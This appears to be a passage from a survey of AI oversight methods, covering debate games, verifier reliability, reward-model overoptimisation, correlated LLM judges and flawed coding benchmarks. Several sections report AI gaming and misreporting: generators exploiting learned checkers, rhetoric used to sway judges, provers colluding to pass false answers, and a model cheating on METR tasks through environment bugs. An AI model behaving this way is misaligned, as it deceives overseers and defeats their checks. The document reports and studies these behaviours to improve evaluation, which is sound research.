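Two provers can also have payoffs that are neither identical nor opposed. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) study this case in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, where the checker pays each prover according to both provers' reports. In their example, the checker must decide whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. The first prover either says no, which earns it $1, or submits a colouring. The second prover then approves the colouring or names a connected pair with the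 same colour, and the checker looks only at that pair.

| After the first prover submits a colouring | First prover | Second prover |
|---|---|---|
| Second prover approves | $2 | $1 |
| Second prover names a real mistake | $0 | $2 |
| Second prover names a false mistake | $2 | $0 |

We can solve the game backwards, starting with the second prover, which earns most by approving valid colourings and exposing invalid ones. The first prover therefore expects $2 for a valid colouring and nothing for an invalid one, so it submits a valid colouring if one exists and otherwise answers no. The payoffs don't sum to a constant, which is useful because the second prover earns money for agreeing with a correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove that separately paid provers can help a checker solve more problems than directly opposed provers can.

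### Experiments with people and language models as checkers

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one generator argues for an answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which checkers were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. In those studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one of these studies, in which stronger consultants made checkers less accurate because the checkers agreed with them more often.

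Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate when the adviser must mislead people half the time. Hammond and Adam-Day note that another of these studies found only a limited benefit of debate over a checker working alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison. The checker sees a stronger model's answer, the debate version adds a critic's assessment of it, and the consultancy version doesn't force anyone to argue for a false answer. The paper reports that debate helps weak checkers. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

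*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) shows the trade-off between a single adviser and debate, using GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B to check claims about Covid-19 and the climate. A single adviser improved both models' accuracy more than debate did when the adviser was right, but reduced it sharply when the adviser was wrong. Debate gave steadier results, though GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the correct debater spoke first.

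The most recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what checkers believed before each discussion, so that existing knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debate. The table gives accuracy for people and for two language models, with the model results taken from one of the paper's analyses. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the discussion had no effect.

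| Checker and format | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |

People became more accurate with debate but not with a single adviser, though those in the debates started out less accurate and had more room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, although a change of that size could be chance. A debate format that helps one checker therefore may not help another.

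*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate during training, when a generator can learn to exploit a checker that is itself a language model. It compares three versions. In the first, Alice only gives an answer. In the second, Bob criticizes her answer, and in the third, Alice also replies to him. When the checker was deliberately weakened, adding Alice's reply raised accuracy almost to the level the standard checker reached with only Bob's criticism. But Bob could easily sway the checker, and Alice's replies came to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against him, so extra rounds may reward rhetoric as well as evidence.

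### Shared errors and shared interests

Debate needs generators of similar strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest giving both roles to the same network, which makes the generators equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots.

Suppose 80% of Alice's answers are correct, and the checker rejects an answer only when Bob exposes a mistake. If Bob exposes 90% of the wrong answers and never objects to a correct one, reliability is 97.6%. Now suppose Bob shares half of Alice's mistakes and never notices them. If he still exposes 90% of the others, he exposes only 45% of all the wrong answers, and reliability falls to 87.9%. A larger reward for exposing mistakes wouldn't help, because Bob doesn't know that the answers he shares with Alice are wrong.

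If the generators share interests, Bob may instead see the mistake and keep quiet. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both generators when both seem honest, but they could then collude on lies that sound consistent. The colouring game has the same weakness if the provers pool their money. When no valid colouring exists, they earn $3 in total if the first submits a false colouring and the second approves it, but only $2 if the second exposes it. Paying them separately doesn't prevent this if they can share the money afterwards. To remove the gain from colluding, the checker's owner would have to pay more than $3 for exposing a real mistake, but the provers could then profit by deliberately making mistakes for each other to expose.

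## Measuring how much reliability the checker adds

When Bob shared half of Alice's mistakes, the reliability of their debate fell from 97.6% to 87.9%. An owner who didn't know the correct answers would have seen only that the checker accepted 91% of the outputs instead of 82%. To find out how much reliability a checker adds, the owner has to compare the reliability of the accepted outputs with the generator's accuracy before any checking.

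### The odds calculation

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, and the generator is right 60% of the time. Acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by 9, from 1.5 to 13.5, so the reliability of accepted solutions is 13.5/14.5 = 93%. The table shows how this reliability changes if the generator adapts or the owner adds a second check.

| Checking | Odds multiplied by | Reliability | Outputs accepted |
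|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | 100% |
| One check | 9 | 93% | 58% |
| One check, false acceptance raised to 60% | 1.5 | 69% | 78% |
| One check, false acceptance raised to 90% | 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | 99% | 49% |
| Two checks with half-correlated errors | 15.5 | 96% | 54% |
| Two checks with fully correlated errors | 9 | 93% | 58% |

If the generator learns to get 60% of its incorrect outputs accepted, reliability falls to 69% while the acceptance rate rises from 58% to 78%. An owner who tracks only the acceptance rate would mistake this for an improvement. If 90% of incorrect outputs are accepted, acceptance no longer depends on correctness, so the checker adds no reliability.

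A second check multiplies the odds by 9 again only if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If the two always give the same verdict, the second adds nothing. (The half-correlated row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two checks' errors, on correct and incorrect outputs alike.)

Aksu proves that the number of independent checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds that an output is correct. Three checks of the original quality raise reliability from 60% to 99.9%. If the generator has raised each check's false acceptance rate to 60%, reaching 99.9% takes 17 checks, and only 17% of correct outputs pass all of them.

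### Checkers that withstand the worst-case generator

Aksu calls the ratio (1 − r)/a the checker's discrimination. A robust checker is one whose discrimination stays above 1 against the worst-case generator. Let a† be the highest false acceptance rate that any generator of incorrect outputs can achieve. The checker is robust at level Λ if

(1 − r)/a† ≥ Λ > 1.

Aksu's theorem states that the odds calculation then still works against a generator that optimises for acceptance, with Λ as the multiplier. If a† equals the acceptance rate for correct outputs, the checker adds no reliability, even if it performs well on ordinary outputs.

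According to Aksu, proof checkers and type systems (rules a compiler uses to reject programs that misuse data) are robust in this sense because their soundness limits false acceptances whatever generator they face. Learned reward models often aren't robust, so systems that depend on them become less reliable as generators optimise against them.

The definition is very strict for a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same output. For each problem, the worst-case generator needs only one mistake that the checker accepts, so a† is the share of problems for which such a mistake exists. A learned checker could reject 99.9% of all possible mistakes and still not meet the definition.

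The theorem adjusts only the false acceptance rate for the worst case, but an adapting generator can change its accuracy too. In Aksu's game the generator gains only from acceptance, so its accuracy need not stay at 60%. If accuracy falls to 20%, a checker with a robust discrimination of 9 raises the odds of a correct output only from 0.25 to 2.25, for a reliability of 69%. The share of correct outputs that the checker accepts may also change, for example if the generator starts writing correct solutions in an unfamiliar style.

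The theorem also multiplies the worst-case ratios of several checks as though their errors were still independent. Suppose each of two checkers would accept some incorrect output on 10% of problems. If their errors were independent, an incorrect output could pass both on 1% of problems. But if the same mistakes fool both checkers, a generator that searches for outputs that pass both will succeed on 10%. Aksu describes the independence assumptions as idealised and leaves the dynamics of adaptive generators for future work.

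### Estimating exploitability

The owner of a learned checker usually can't calculate a†, but can estimate how far a generator could exploit the checker. To do this, the owner freezes the checker and optimises the generator against it, as in Anil and colleagues' tests. The rise in the generator's payoff is an estimate of its exploitability. Researchers who study games such as poker often assign this number to the frozen player instead, as a measure of that player's weakness.

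Finding the exact best response in a large game is impractical because it requires working through every possible course of play. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) suggests learning an approximate best response instead. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for a good response.

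A player's results against ordinary opponents can understate how much it would lose to the worst possible one. In a small poker game, a trained player lost an average of 0.72 per game to a strong opponent, but would have lost about 2.4 per game to its worst possible opponent. Similarly, a checker's error rate on existing outputs can be lower than its error rate on outputs designed to fool it.

The search gives a lower bound on how much the best response gains. If it finds a generator that gains 0.2, the best response gains at least 0.2. If it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. Timbers and colleagues compared two kinds of search against simple strategies in a restricted form of Texas hold'em, where they could calculate the true values. The figures are in big blinds (a standard forced bet) per game, summed over the two seats.

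| Frozen strategy | True gain available | Found by learned search | Found by a search with built-in poker rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each of the two searches missed about a third of the gain against one strategy and almost none against the other. The higher of the two results was within about 1% of the true value for both strategies, which is a good reason to run different kinds of search and keep the highest result. The owner should then measure the winning generator on fresh problems, since the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

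The amount of training an attacker needs also helps measure a checker's reliability. Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program with one obscure weakness is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a perfect opponent always beats both. For this reason, Kirchner and colleagues counted training steps when they attacked their finished checkers.

In a mixed-motive game, we can't tell from the generator's gain whether the checker has failed. Suppose training against the frozen checker raises acceptance from 58% to 82%. The generator may have raised its accuracy from 60% to 90% while the checker's error rates stayed the same, which makes reliability 99%. Or its accuracy may have stayed at 60% while it raised the checker's false acceptance rate from 10% to 70%, which makes reliability 66%. The owner has to label some outputs independently to tell these cases apart.

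### Optimising too far against a learned reward

Exploitability describes the end of the search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens during the search, as a language model optimises a frozen learned reward. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the larger model's preferences between pairs of responses and served as checkers.

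Gao and colleagues optimised against these checkers in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n responses and the checker picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the generator's weights change to raise the checker's score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, although the checker's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. The true score, relative to the start, closely followed

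best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each checker. After fitting the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 responses, Gao and colleagues used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

The formulas imply that in best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence when the score returns to its starting level is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

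Random noise in the checker can't explain the fall. If the checker's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, each extra point from the checker would bring half a point of true score on average. The true score would lag behind the checker's score but keep rising. The checker's errors must therefore follow some other pattern, such as growing larger on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

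Larger checkers and more training data raised the peak, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought almost no improvement. A larger generator gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that the true score at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

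Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preference data without first fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true score. Correcting for response length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

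Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true scores of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the checker learns from M comparisons and the generator may move a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true score is at most

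σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit comes from whichever is smaller, the freedom to optimise or the information in the data. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough well-chosen comparisons, the gain can come within a constant factor of the ceiling.

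Data therefore has diminishing returns. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37%. If the number of comparisons doubles, the owner could justifiably raise K by about 0.7. In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so this means the owner could double n as well.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range, using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true scores and checkers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest checker, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Neither the theorem's upper nor its lower limit falls as K grows, so the theorem doesn't explain why the true score falls past the peak. The experiments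 selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a generator. Neither study used human judgements as the truth.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Owners often try to strengthen a learned checker by taking a vote among several language models. This helps less than the odds calculation suggests, because the models tend to fail on the same outputs. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, the votes vary as much as those of

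n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. However many judges the owner adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/4.13 = 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent judges.

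The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect items on which people disagree. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the loss, and a test on preferences between pairs of responses gave a similar figure, 2.0 effective judges.

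Other panels have the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt provided as much information as about 2.6 independent ones. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so mixing families helped somewhat. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

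The owner can't tell from the number of effective judges which problems a panel will get wrong. Suppose every judge is right 95% of the time on nine tenths of problems, but only 20% of the time on the remaining tenth, which cont
ain a trap. The correlation between the judges' errors is 0.46, so no panel is equivalent to more than about 2.2 independent judges. A very large panel would get almost all the ordinary problems right and almost all the traps wrong. Aksu proves in general that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of problems on which each judge is right less than half the time.

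Errors shared between the checker and the generator matter even more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to their answers and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

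Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A checker's false acceptance rate measured on one generator may therefore underestimate its rate on another generator that is more similar to the checker.

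Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, choosing a checker from another company will give less protection over time. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, and Goel and colleagues note that their findings are correlations and don't establish the cause.

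### Two imperfect scorers

The programs that score AI systems are checkers too. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

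| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. Counting cheating as success credits the model with outputs that METR has identified as illegitimate. Counting it as failure, METR's usual method, could make the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, or too high if METR missed some cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the numbers robust. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

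Cheating causes false acceptances, while the tests in SWE-bench Verified often caused false rejections. This benchmark has 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

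- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details, such as the name of a function, that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are affected. An audit of failures is also good at finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss those that are too lenient.

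False rejections reduce reliability as well as coverage. If the checker in the odds calculation accepted 50% of correct outputs instead of 90%, acceptance would multiply the odds by 5, and reliability would be 88% instead of 93%. Strict tests can also favour memory over skill, because a model that remembers the original fix may know the function name that the tests require. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks.

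OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers judged insufficient checking to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the public tasks are broken, at least a tenth of them must be broken tasks that the models passed.

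### A procedure for judging a trained pair

1. Define correctness without reference to the checker's verdict. Have people or a trusted program label a random sample of the trained generator's outputs, including ones that the checker rejected.
2. Estimate the generator's accuracy and the checker's two error rates from that sample. Report reliability beside the accuracy before checking and the share of outputs accepted.
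3. Freeze the checker and optimise new generators against it, using several kinds of search. Test each on fresh problems and record its gain, its false acceptance rate and the training it needed. If none of 300 incorrect outputs gets through, the false acceptance rate for that generator is probably below 1%, but another generator may do better.
4. Measure true accuracy at several points during optimisation, and keep the generator from the point where it was highest.
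5. If there are several checkers, measure how often the second accepts outputs that the first has already accepted, separately for correct and incorrect ones. Use these rates in the odds calculation in place of the second checker's overall rates.
6. Inspect samples of both passes and failures for flaws in the scoring. If reasonable people could score some cases differently, report the result under each rule.
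7. Repeat the tests whenever either system changes.
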